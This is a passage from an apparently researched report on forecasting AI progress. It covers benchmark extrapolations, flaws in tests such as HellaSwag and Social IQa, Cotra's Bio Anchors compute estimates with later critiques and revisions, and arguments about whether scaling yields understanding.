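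People do not score 100% on these tests either, so the figure overstates what a model needs to match them. Caballero and Neal also sorted the tests by how far scaling alone might go. They judged it a workable route to human level for about half of the tasks:

| Prospect of reaching human level by scaling | Tests |
|---|---|
| Good | LAMBADA, TriviaQA (trivia questions), CoQA |
| Possible | Winogrande, SAT analogies |
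| Poorer | ANLI, SuperGLUE |

*Predictions for GPT-N* had listed LAMBADA and CoQA among the tests whose scores were flattening out. Both judgements can be right, because GPT-3 was only about 3 points behind people on CoQA, and a flattening curve matters less when the remaining gap is that small.

Caballero and Neal thought their extrapolations were highly uncertain because scores can jump suddenly once a model passes some threshold size, as GPT-3's did in arithmetic. They called these jumps phase transitions.

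### Four tests at DeepMind

DeepMind's Gopher, described in 2021, is larger than GPT-3, with 280 billion parameters, and DeepMind had trained smaller versions on the same data. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) tested six sizes, from 44 million parameters up to Gopher, on four tests of everyday knowledge. The tests were HellaSwag, Winogrande, PIQA and Social IQa. PIQA asks which of two ways to carry out a household task would work, and Social IQa asks about people's motives and feelings, with three possible answers.

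To estimate the size that would match people, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters. They used scores from zero-shot tests, which have no solved examples in the prompt. The last column of the table shows the result of refitting the line to their published scores.

| Test | People | Gopher | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Published estimate (parameters) | Refitted estimate (parameters) |
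|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95% | 79.1% | 14.2 | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| PIQA | 95% | 80.5% | 4.8 | 102 trillion | 99 trillion |
| Winogrande | 94% | 71.1% | 5.7 | over 2,000 trillion | 2,300 trillion |
| Social IQa | 84% | 50.2% | 2.1 | over 10¹⁸ | about 10²⁷ |

The refitted figures agree with the published ones on the first three tests. On Social IQa, the published figure is a lower bound, and the fitted line gives a size nine orders of magnitude larger. At 2.1 points for every tenfold increase in size, a model 34 points behind people would need 16 more tenfold increases. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that training ever larger models might not reach human performance in the near future, and suggested that training on images or explicitly teaching the model common sense could be more efficient. An 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on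 six common-sense datasets already beat Gopher by more than 10 points on each of the four tests.

The estimates depend heavily on whether the prompt includes solved examples. With 64 examples in the prompt, Gopher's score on Social IQa rose from 50.2% to 57.5%, while the smaller models gained less or nothing. A straight line fitted to these scores reaches 84% at about 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters, ten orders of magnitude fewer than without the examples. On Winogrande, the examples reduce the estimate from 2,300 trillion parameters to about 375 trillion. The line through GPT-3's few-shot scores gave 8 trillion for the same test.

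The wording of the prompt and the rule for choosing an answer also affect the score. Hoffmann and colleagues varied both on a model with about 7 billion parameters, and its HellaSwag score ranged from 50.8% to 70.5%. On their own line relating score to size, a gain of 19.7 points corresponds to a 24-fold increase in size.

### One line, drawn several ways

HellaSwag seems to be the easiest of the four tests to extrapolate, since scores rise quickly and steadily with size. But the estimate of 1.4 trillion depends on which scores go into the fit. The table gives the scores and the results of an answer-only test, in which the model sees the four possible endings but not the story.

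| Parameters | Score | Score without the story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 28.0% | 25.8% | 2.2 |
| 117 million | 33.5% | 29.2% | 4.3 |
| 417 million | 44.1% | 35.6% | 8.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 56.7% | 43.2% | 13.5 |
| 7.1 billion | 69.5% | 50.4% | 19.1 |
| 280 billion | 79.1% | 57.0% | 22.1 |

The straight line through all six scores is

accuracy = 14.2 × log₁₀(parameters) − 77.9

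and it reaches 95% when the logarithm is about 12.2, or 1.5 trillion parameters. But the line fits the large models badly. It predicts 62% for the model with 7.1 billion parameters, which scored 69.5%, and 85% for Gopher, which scored 79.1%. The scores are bending away from the line, so the next models should fall further below it.

The next table repeats the calculation with different sets of scores and both shapes of curve. The S-curve here runs from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 100%.

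| Scores used | Straight line reaches 95% at | S-curve reaches 95% at |
|---|---|---|
| The five smaller models | 150 billion parameters | 130 billion |
| All six models | 1.5 trillion | 3 trillion |
| The two largest models | 123 trillion | 14,000 trillion |

Gopher's score disproves the forecast in the top row. Extrapolating from only the five smaller models would have predicted human accuracy at 150 billion parameters and a perfect score at Gopher's size. Both curves through the two largest models account for the slowdown in improvement, but their estimates of the needed size differ by a factor of more than 100 because two points cannot show whether the slowdown will continue.

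Hoffmann and colleagues mention a test of the longer extrapolations in a footnote. Another developer's model with 530 billion parameters scored 80.2% on HellaSwag, where the line through all six sizes predicts 89% and the line through the two largest predicts 81%. On Winogrande it scored 73%, and the line through all six sizes predicts 73.1%. On PIQA it scored 82%, and the prediction was 84%. Doubling the size was therefore a fair test of the lines, but the published estimates for three of the four benchmarks require extrapolating hundreds of times further or more.

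### Answers without questions

Hoffmann and colleagues based their main criticism of earlier work on the answer-only test. If a test needs common sense, a model that sees the answers without the question should do no better than guessing. Gopher came close to that on Winogrande (50.8%, against 50% for guessing) and Social IQa (36.3%, against 33%). It did much better than guessing on HellaSwag (57.0%, against 25%) and PIQA (73.2%, against 50%). The right answers on HellaSwag and PIQA evidently read more like ordinary text than the wrong ones, so a good model of text can often pick them out without the question.

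Larger models are also better at this, so part of the rise in the scores has nothing to do with the questions. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended looking at the difference between the two scores. On PIQA that difference did not grow between the model with 7.1 billion parameters (7.4 points) and Gopher (7.3 points), which is 39 times larger. On HellaSwag the difference was still growing at Gopher's size, but more slowly than the score.

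### How the trends held up

The trends predicted the scores of the next generation of models better than the spread of the estimates would suggest. In 2022 Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his chart without changing the curves, which he had fitted only to GPT-3 and its smaller versions. PaLM's average score fell exactly on the trend.

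| Compared with the trend | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE |
| On it | common sense, reading |
| Below | sentence completion, ambiguous pronouns, question answering |

Finnveden did not rely much on the average, because the category weights were arbitrary. He had also expected two years of better methods to push PaLM above the curve, so a result on the trend was slightly disappointing for scaling. PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3's, so the test covered less than one of the five to six orders of magnitude in his forecast.

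In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 to his analysis and switched to DeepMind's revised scaling law, under which smaller models trained on more text reach a given loss with less compute. The switch alone cut the estimated compute for a 90% average score from about 10²⁸ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁶, or from 32,000 times GPT-3's compute to 1,600 times.

Missing data made PaLM 2 and GPT-4 imperfect tests of the trend. Google had not published the size of PaLM 2, so Finnveden relied on leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Its average performance was slightly above or slightly below the trend, depending on how he converted those figures into compute. For GPT-4 he used Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his chart. GPT-4 did better than expected on a set of grade-school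 science questions, as expected on HellaSwag, and worse on Winogrande and on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. Its average was on the trend, though Finnveden thought improvements in training should have put it higher.

David Owen tested the general method on many more models in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected the scores of 36 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large set of varied tasks. The models had 11 designs and spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. As Finnveden had done, Owen converted each model's size and training text into a loss, expressed the loss as the compute an efficient training run would need to reach it, and fitted S-curves to the scores. He then refitted the curves without the largest models, used them to predict those models' scores, and compared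 the predictions with the actual scores.

Predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew further out. The fit also had to include models that had already made some progress, because a curve fitted only to models that do poorly cannot show when a steep rise will begin. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, especially those scored as multiple choice.

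HellaSwag scores rose by 6 points for each tenfold increase in size between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so an error of 6 points in a predicted score changes the estimated size by a factor of 10. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for PIQA, Winogrande and Social IQa each rest on a single multiple-choice test, the kind that Owen found least predictable, and reach between two and a half and 16 orders of magnitude beyond Gopher. Owen extrapolated less far beyond the data in his own forecast. He expected models to pass the human level on BIG-Bench, which he put at 80%, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of it happening by 5 × 10²⁶.

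### What later models scored

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, nearly matching the 95.6% for people. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 64 times GPT-3's training compute, so Barba's multiple of about 100 was fairly close for that test, if read as a multiple of compute. On Winogrande, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, 6.5 points below people.

Much smaller models later outscored Gopher. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues tested several open models on HellaSwag. They scored each ending by its probability, as Hoffmann and colleagues had.

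| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | HellaSwag without the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 79% | 57% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 87% | 65% |

SmolLM2 did as well as the 7.1-billion-parameter version of Gopher with about a quarter of the parameters. OLMo 2 scored 87%, 8 points more than the largest Gopher, with about a ninth of the parameters. The line through Gopher's two largest sizes reaches 87% at almost 6 trillion parameters, 180 times as many as OLMo 2 has. Qwen 2.5 got 92% when Chizhov and colleagues showed it all four endings at once and asked it to choose.

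The progress looks smaller in the last column. Both 32-billion-parameter models gained 22 points from seeing the story, the same as Gopher. By the measure Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, these models had matched Gopher at a much smaller size, but their higher scores came from being better at picking the right ending without the story.

On Social IQa, the forecast was far too high. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a sample of its questions, with ten solved examples in the prompt and all three answer choices shown. Yi 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, scored 87.0%, as did the 34-billion-parameter version. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 80.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues had taken 84% as the human score and expected a model to need over 10¹⁸ parameters to reach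 it, more than 100 million times as many as Yi 9B has.

The two tests differ slightly because Gopher never saw the answers side by side. That disadvantage came from the testing method, but the straight-line estimate had counted it as an effect of model size. People in Palta and colleagues' own study scored 89.1% on the same questions, so Yi was still about 2 points behind.

The results on PIQA are less dramatic. Chizhov and colleagues measured 86.4% for Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model Google released in 2025, compared with 80.5% for Gopher and 95% for people. Gemma 3 still scored 77.1% when it was shown only the answers. On Winogrande, where the answers alone don't reveal which is correct, it scored 58.9%, below Gopher's 71.1%. Newer models of a given size are not better on every test or under every testing method.

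### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A human score is a poor target if the test contains mistakes. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public HellaSwag set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human readers. They found that about 8% of the questions had more than one correct ending, and in about 1% the ending marked as correct was not the best one. In 85%, at least one of the wrong endings was wildly implausible. In one, the advice is to improve the color of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". An early OpenAI language model wrote the wrong endings, and it was far worse at writing than the models now being tested.

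These faults push the scores in opposite directions. A reader who understood every story perfectly would still lose about 4 points guessing when two endings fit, and another point to wrong answer keys, so the ceiling is roughly 95%. People and GPT-4 both scored about that. Differences between systems near that level are weak evidence about their common sense. At lower scores, silly wrong endings make the test easier than it should be.

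Palta and colleagues found a similar problem in Social IQa by asking people to rate each answer on its own, from impossible to very likely. In 22.4% of the sampled questions, the highest-rated answer was not the one marked as correct. One question says that Ash redeemed themselves by retaking a failed test, and asks whether Ash feels relieved, accomplished or proud. The raters favored "proud", which is marked as wrong. On the questions without this problem, people and the 34-billion-parameter Yi model both scored 94.4%. On the others, people scored 71.2% and Yi 61.5%, so the whole gap between them came from questions whose answers are open to dispute.

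The forecasts also depend on the choice of human score. If Hoffmann and colleagues had used Palta and colleagues' human score of 89.1% instead of 84%, their line for Social IQa would have implied about 270 times more parameters.

Leaked test questions, the other obvious worry, do not explain the results on HellaSwag. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training data to remove documents that overlapped heavily with the tests. When Chizhov and colleagues took away the story, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, including many wrong ones, which a model that had memorized the answers would not make. The questions with unchanged choices were also no closer to the published training questions than the others. Chizhov and colleagues could not rule out leakage in models whose training data is secret, such as GPT-4.

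### A human score and human ability

Finnveden's best guess in 2020 was that a larger language model that could beat all of these benchmarks would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks. But he thought it could easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling, and routine research and coding help. He was more impressed by few-shot scores than by those of fine-tuned models, because a model that sees at most 100 examples has less chance to pick up accidental patterns in a test.

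A language researcher commenting on the forecast thought that even this overrated the benchmarks. Human scores on such tests fall short of 100% largely because the questions are ambiguous, and people answering them with no context and nothing at stake interpret them differently. A model can match that score by giving a plausible answer to each ambiguous question without detecting the ambiguity. The researcher said that matching human scores on SuperGLUE had not changed much in the world. The comment's recommendations were tests that change a question slightly to see whether the model's answer changes as it should, and tests in which people search for questions the model gets wrong. ANLI, one of the tests on which GPT-3 did worst, is based on the second idea.

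Finnveden agreed that a model would have a much harder time if it had to beat people on every question anyone could devise, but he did not think this mattered much in practice. He argued that people and models are built so differently that each will always be worse at some things, and that by the time models are better at everything, they will be vastly better at most things. In chess, for example, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but teams of people and computers could still beat computers alone for years afterwards. Requiring computers to be better in every position would have put the date of their victory at least 20 years too late.

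Finnveden thought the useful question was how reliable a model must be for a typical job. Many benchmarks keep only questions that earlier models got wrong, so he guessed that 90% on most of them would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary conversation. The researcher answered that multiple-choice questions without context are a poor guide to reliability at work. Where people's scores are low, matching them only shows that the people were unreliable too. A journalist, for instance, must decide what is news, whom to call and which sources to trust, and no benchmark of the time tested these skills.

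Both sides were guessing about how well benchmark scores carry over to other tasks, and researchers have since measured this for common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the same four tests that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. They also tested the models on eight other tasks that depend on everyday knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, understanding an indirect request or recognizing sarcasm. If the four tests measured common sense in general, the models that did best on them should also have done best on the other tasks.

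On average, a model's rank changed by six places out of 23 between a benchmark and one of the other tasks. Benchmark scores predicted performance well on only two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about how objects change during a story. Even for those two, the link lost statistical significance once Gevers and Daelemans accounted for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, though 23 models are too few to rule out a link. Corrected versions of the four benchmarks, made to remove faults like those in HellaSwag, did not predict the other tasks any better.

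## Estimating the needed size from the human brain

Some forecasts extrapolated from existing models' results on next-word prediction and benchmarks. Others started from the human brain and estimated how large a model would have to be to match it.

### Synapses and parameters

The simplest method counts synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to one another. Learning strengthens or weakens synapses much as training adjusts parameters, so people often treat one synapse as equivalent to one parameter. The human brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, some 1,100 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. Estimates of the synapse count range from roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or about 570 to 5,700 times GPT-3's parameter count.

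Much of the brain handles sight, movement and other things that a language model doesn't need. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden considered counting only the share of the brain that processes language. If that share were a tenth, the multiple would fall to about 110. But he wasn't sure this correction was fair, because he had no idea whether language takes up more or less of the brain than planning or scientific insight, which matter more.

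Size is also a poor guide to skill. GPT-2-small predicts the next token better than people do, with fewer than one parameter for every million synapses in the brain. Training compute also depends on how much text the model trains on, so a synapse count alone isn't enough to estimate the compute, the cost or when such a model would be built.

### The 100-trillion-parameter rumour

The synapse comparison helped spread a false rumour about GPT-4. In August 2021, Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. He said he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. OpenAI had made no such announcement. The figure was about 570 times GPT-3's size and matched a common estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, so readers could easily take it to mean that GPT-4 would be as large as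 a brain. A popular chart showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted the figure within weeks. According to the forum post *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), he told an online meetup that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. The rumour persisted, and when an interviewer from the newsletter StrictlyVC asked about the chart in January 2023, Altman called it "complete bullshit".

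The compute alone made the rumour of a 100-trillion-parameter model unlikely. Training one on only 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 had, would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10¹¹, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Under DeepMind's revised scaling law, such a model would also need far more text. A table in *GPT-4 Predictions* gives about 645 trillion tokens for a model of only 10 trillion parameters, while one estimate put the world's supply of high-quality text at 10 trillion tokens.

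### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra made a much more careful comparison with the brain in *Draft report on AI timelines*, which became known as "Bio Anchors". Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, posted the report in September 2020. It runs to more than 200 pages and estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much. She warned that the numbers were still changing and that the conclusions were not yet the foundation's official view.

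Her central calculation assumes that a transformative model needs about as much computing power as a brain:

1. **Brain operations per second.** Cotra's range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶, with a median of 10¹⁵. For a sense of the scale, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each pass on one signal per second, at five operations per signal, come to 10¹⁵.
2. **Operations for a model.** A model built with 2020 methods may use its operations less well than a brain does. Human-made devices tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. On the other hand, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed about as sophisticated as a bee. Cotra weighed such comparisons by judgement and settled on ten times the brain's figure, or 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process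 as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words.
3. **Parameters.** She assumed that the model would run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second and that each parameter would cost 1 to 100 operations per run. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. The median was 3 × 10¹⁴, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size.
4. **Samples.** Larger models need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, which gives about 10¹³ samples for a model of the median size.
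5. **Horizon length.** This is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts text can check itself after every token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. A model learning to run a research project might have to finish the project first.

The training compute is the product of steps 2, 4 and 5. With a horizon of H subjective seconds, it is 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H, or 10²⁹ × H FLOP. Cotra's short-horizon case runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 32 seconds. That horizon gives 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 10 million times GPT-3's compute. Her own medians were 3 to 30 times higher, probably because she combined whole ranges of values rather than their midpoints.

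Cotra also made three other estimates. The first counted the operations a brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ per second, that is only 10²⁴, about three times GPT-3's compute, but she raised it a great deal because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The second assumed as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and a horizon of years. The third counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time, with an average brain like a nematode worm's.

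| Estimate | Median compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 30,000 times | 5% |
| Brain-sized, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 30 million times | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10 billion times | 10% |
| Brain-sized, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 100 billion times | 30% |
| Brain-sized, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 300 trillion times | 15% |
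| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ times | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the draft, lists some medians that differ from those in the table by a factor of three to ten, and it swaps the weights for the shortest and longest horizons. These differences are small next to the 13 orders of magnitude between the first row and the last.

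### From compute to dates

Cotra then projected when somebody could pay for this. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, up to a limit. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

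The middle horizon, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, shows how these trends combine. Cotra assumed that better methods could cut that requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. Halving every two years reaches that limit before 2045, leaving 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. By 2045 a dollar buys 10²⁰ FLOP, so the training run costs $300 billion. One percent of American GDP would then be about $440 billion if growth were 3% a year, so the run is just affordable. In Cotra's model the trends flatten gradually as they near their limits, which makes the date somewhat later.

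Across all the estimates, the model gave about an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, when unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too low for later decades, when researchers would have had time to find cheaper methods.

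### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He distrusted the biological estimates and expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and a steady gain in efficiency does not describe that kind of change. He also argued that if deep learning would not reach human level until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method first, so human-level AI would arrive before Cotra's median date.

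Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a loose upper bound. This answers the objection that a cheaper route might exist, but it also means that the median of 2052 was never a best guess about what researchers would do.

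Cotra called the right horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Moving from the middle of the shortest range to the middle of the longest multiplies the compute by a million, and nobody could look up the right value or extrapolate it from a trend. Finnveden found that Cotra's estimate of a model's size roughly agreed with his benchmark curves, but he was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent quantity.

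David Roodman reviewed the report in April 2020, before its release. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mainly criticises its "ecumenical" approach, which spreads weight over rival hypotheses, so the final distribution depends heavily on weights that come from judgement. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo changed the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, which shows how much the inputs matter. When a critic asked why he did not simply admit that the intuition came first and the parameters after, Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

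The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since with enough cheap compute even rerunning evolution becomes affordable. He added in passing that her forecast of how methods would improve rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra had written in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

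### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She explained the changes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

The most important was that she lowered the bar for what the model had to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because that would speed up the field and soon lead to the more general model. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist from a given starting point, automated researchers that sped up the field tenfold would need one.

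The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had included long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and training this ability might require many examples of learning something from scratch. She had seen little progress toward it. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, took a couple of hours to work out rules that a person would pick up in under a minute. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need to learn so efficiently, since it could train on enormous amounts of existing code.

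She therefore added a new estimate for a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain and trained mostly on text, with a horizon of about one second instead of 32. In the multiplication above, that lowers the requirement to about 10²⁹ FLOP. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated. She expected growing investment to speed up research on chips and methods.

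DeepMind's revised scaling law lowered Finnveden's estimates but raised the amount of training data Cotra's forecast required. Finnveden was aiming for a given loss, whereas Cotra had fixed the model's size by reference to the brain, and the new law calls for much more text for a model of a given size. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the model it built to test the law, on about 21 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Cotra's median model would need more than 600 times the 10¹³ samples she had assumed.

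One commenter objected that discovering a cheaper way to train models should never make AI seem further away. Another suggested that the brain may be larger than a learner with unlimited data needs to be, because a person can take in only so much in a lifetime, while a company can give a model far more text. A smaller model might then match the brain by training for longer. If so, the number of synapses overstates the number of parameters needed.

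Cotra's forecasts have moved earlier since then. In a later exchange she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone well short of transformative AI. Her 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032.

### Comparing the forecast with events

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but that she had greatly underestimated how fast methods would improve. His figures came from John Crox, who in 2025 had checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against data from Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods,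 therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

Over five years, the difference comes to a factor of about 230. The error about methods accounts for a factor of about 65. Faster growth in compute accounts for the remaining factor of three or four, partly because companies trained their models for longer, which the forecasts had left out.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as a transformative model. Later research found that the rate depends heavily on the task, with slower gains on easy tasks than at the frontier, where there is more left to discover.

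When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median moved to 2030. Cotra's original model had given less than a 10% chance of a date that early. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had warned that Cotra's model was probably overconfident, because it used single fixed values for how fast methods would improve and chips would get cheaper.

Alexander concluded that one misjudged parameter had ruined an otherwise good forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagreed, noting that Cotra's own 2022 revision lists about five changes, none of which simply raises the rate at which methods improve. The lower bar and the shorter horizon change what the model must be able to do and how it must learn, and better data on methods would not have produced them. The corrected model's agreement with 2030 is also weaker support than it looks, because that date comes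 from other people's current forecasts, not from an observed event.

The estimates based on the brain are harder to check, because nobody yet knows how much compute transformative AI takes. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 10.7 a year for five years gives about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest training runs of 2025, measured in compute of 2020 quality. That is above the human-lifetime estimate of 10²⁸. AI had not changed the world as much as the industrial revolution by then, so that estimate was probably too low, as Cotra had suspected when she gave it only 5% weight. The higher estimates could still be right. Alexander found that using only the estimate for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low estimates cancel out.

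Some evidence about horizon length comes from METR, which tests AI systems and now employs Cotra. METR measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. This is related to the horizon in Cotra's report, but hers describes the data a model needs during training. If models had to train on week-long samples to do week-long work, models trained mostly on next-token prediction should fail at long tasks. Yet METR's corrected estimate of March 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Companies also train such models on longer tasks later, so the result doesn't show that predicting text is enough, but it counts against the longest horizons.

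Cotra came to doubt that very long tasks pose a separate kind of difficulty. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she noted that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among themselves, but teams routinely split a year-long software project into pieces that take weeks. If all long projects could be fully divided this way, AI systems that could reliably do 80 hours of work could keep making progress on a project of any length, with some of them managing the others. She expected this to be only partly true, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months.

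## Arguments that a larger GPT-3 would not be enough

The forecasts based on prediction, benchmarks and the brain assume that a large enough language model would match people. Several researchers and writers disputed this in 2020 and 2021. Some argued that larger models would gain little. Others expected the gains to continue but thought models would need something besides size to match people. The critics disagreed with the supporters of scale about how much a lower loss would help models match people, but none predicted that the loss would stop falling.

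### From prediction to understanding

Branwen made the fullest argument for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and the persistence of objects that nobody is looking at, so a model has to pick these things up to predict the writing well. It learns the easy regularities first, because they lower the loss most. Branwen described the stages in bits per character:

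1. Guessing at random costs 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers the loss to about 5.
2. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish.
3. Learning which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", lowers it below 3.
4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to mean something.
5. Between 1 and 2 bits, the model writes a few sentences at a time that sound human.

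The remaining errors are failures to make sense, such as a story that describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, or an essay that strays from its argument. To avoid them, the model must predict passages that a person could follow only by reasoning, such as a dinner party where a dozen guests scheme against one another. Branwen concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

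A model might instead lower its loss by memorizing text. Branwen answered with the example of arithmetic. A few sums take less room to store than a method of addition, so memorizing works at first. But the web contains far too many sums to store, and the method eventually becomes the simplest way to predict them. GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic fits this account.

The argument that a model could learn to reason by training on text had long seemed logical but unconvincing to Branwen. Branwen thought a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its new abilities appeared after only a few million dollars' worth of compute.

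The numbers in the essay also show a weakness in the argument. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has to guess between "he" and "she" adds 1 bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the whole sentence. Branwen estimated that errors such as confusing the living and the dead add less than 0.0001 bits per character, which is under one part in 5,000 of GPT-3's loss. The loss can therefore fall a long way while such errors remain, and we cannot tell from the argument how low it must go before they disappear.

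Branwen asked how anyone could say that a model lacked understanding if it predicted every string as well as a person. By Shlegeris and colleagues' measurements, GPT-3 already predicted ordinary web text better than people on average, yet it made mistakes that no adult would make. Branwen's condition is stricter than predicting better on average because it covers every string, including rare and difficult ones, so a model's average loss doesn't show whether the model meets it.

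### The GPT-3 paper's own doubts

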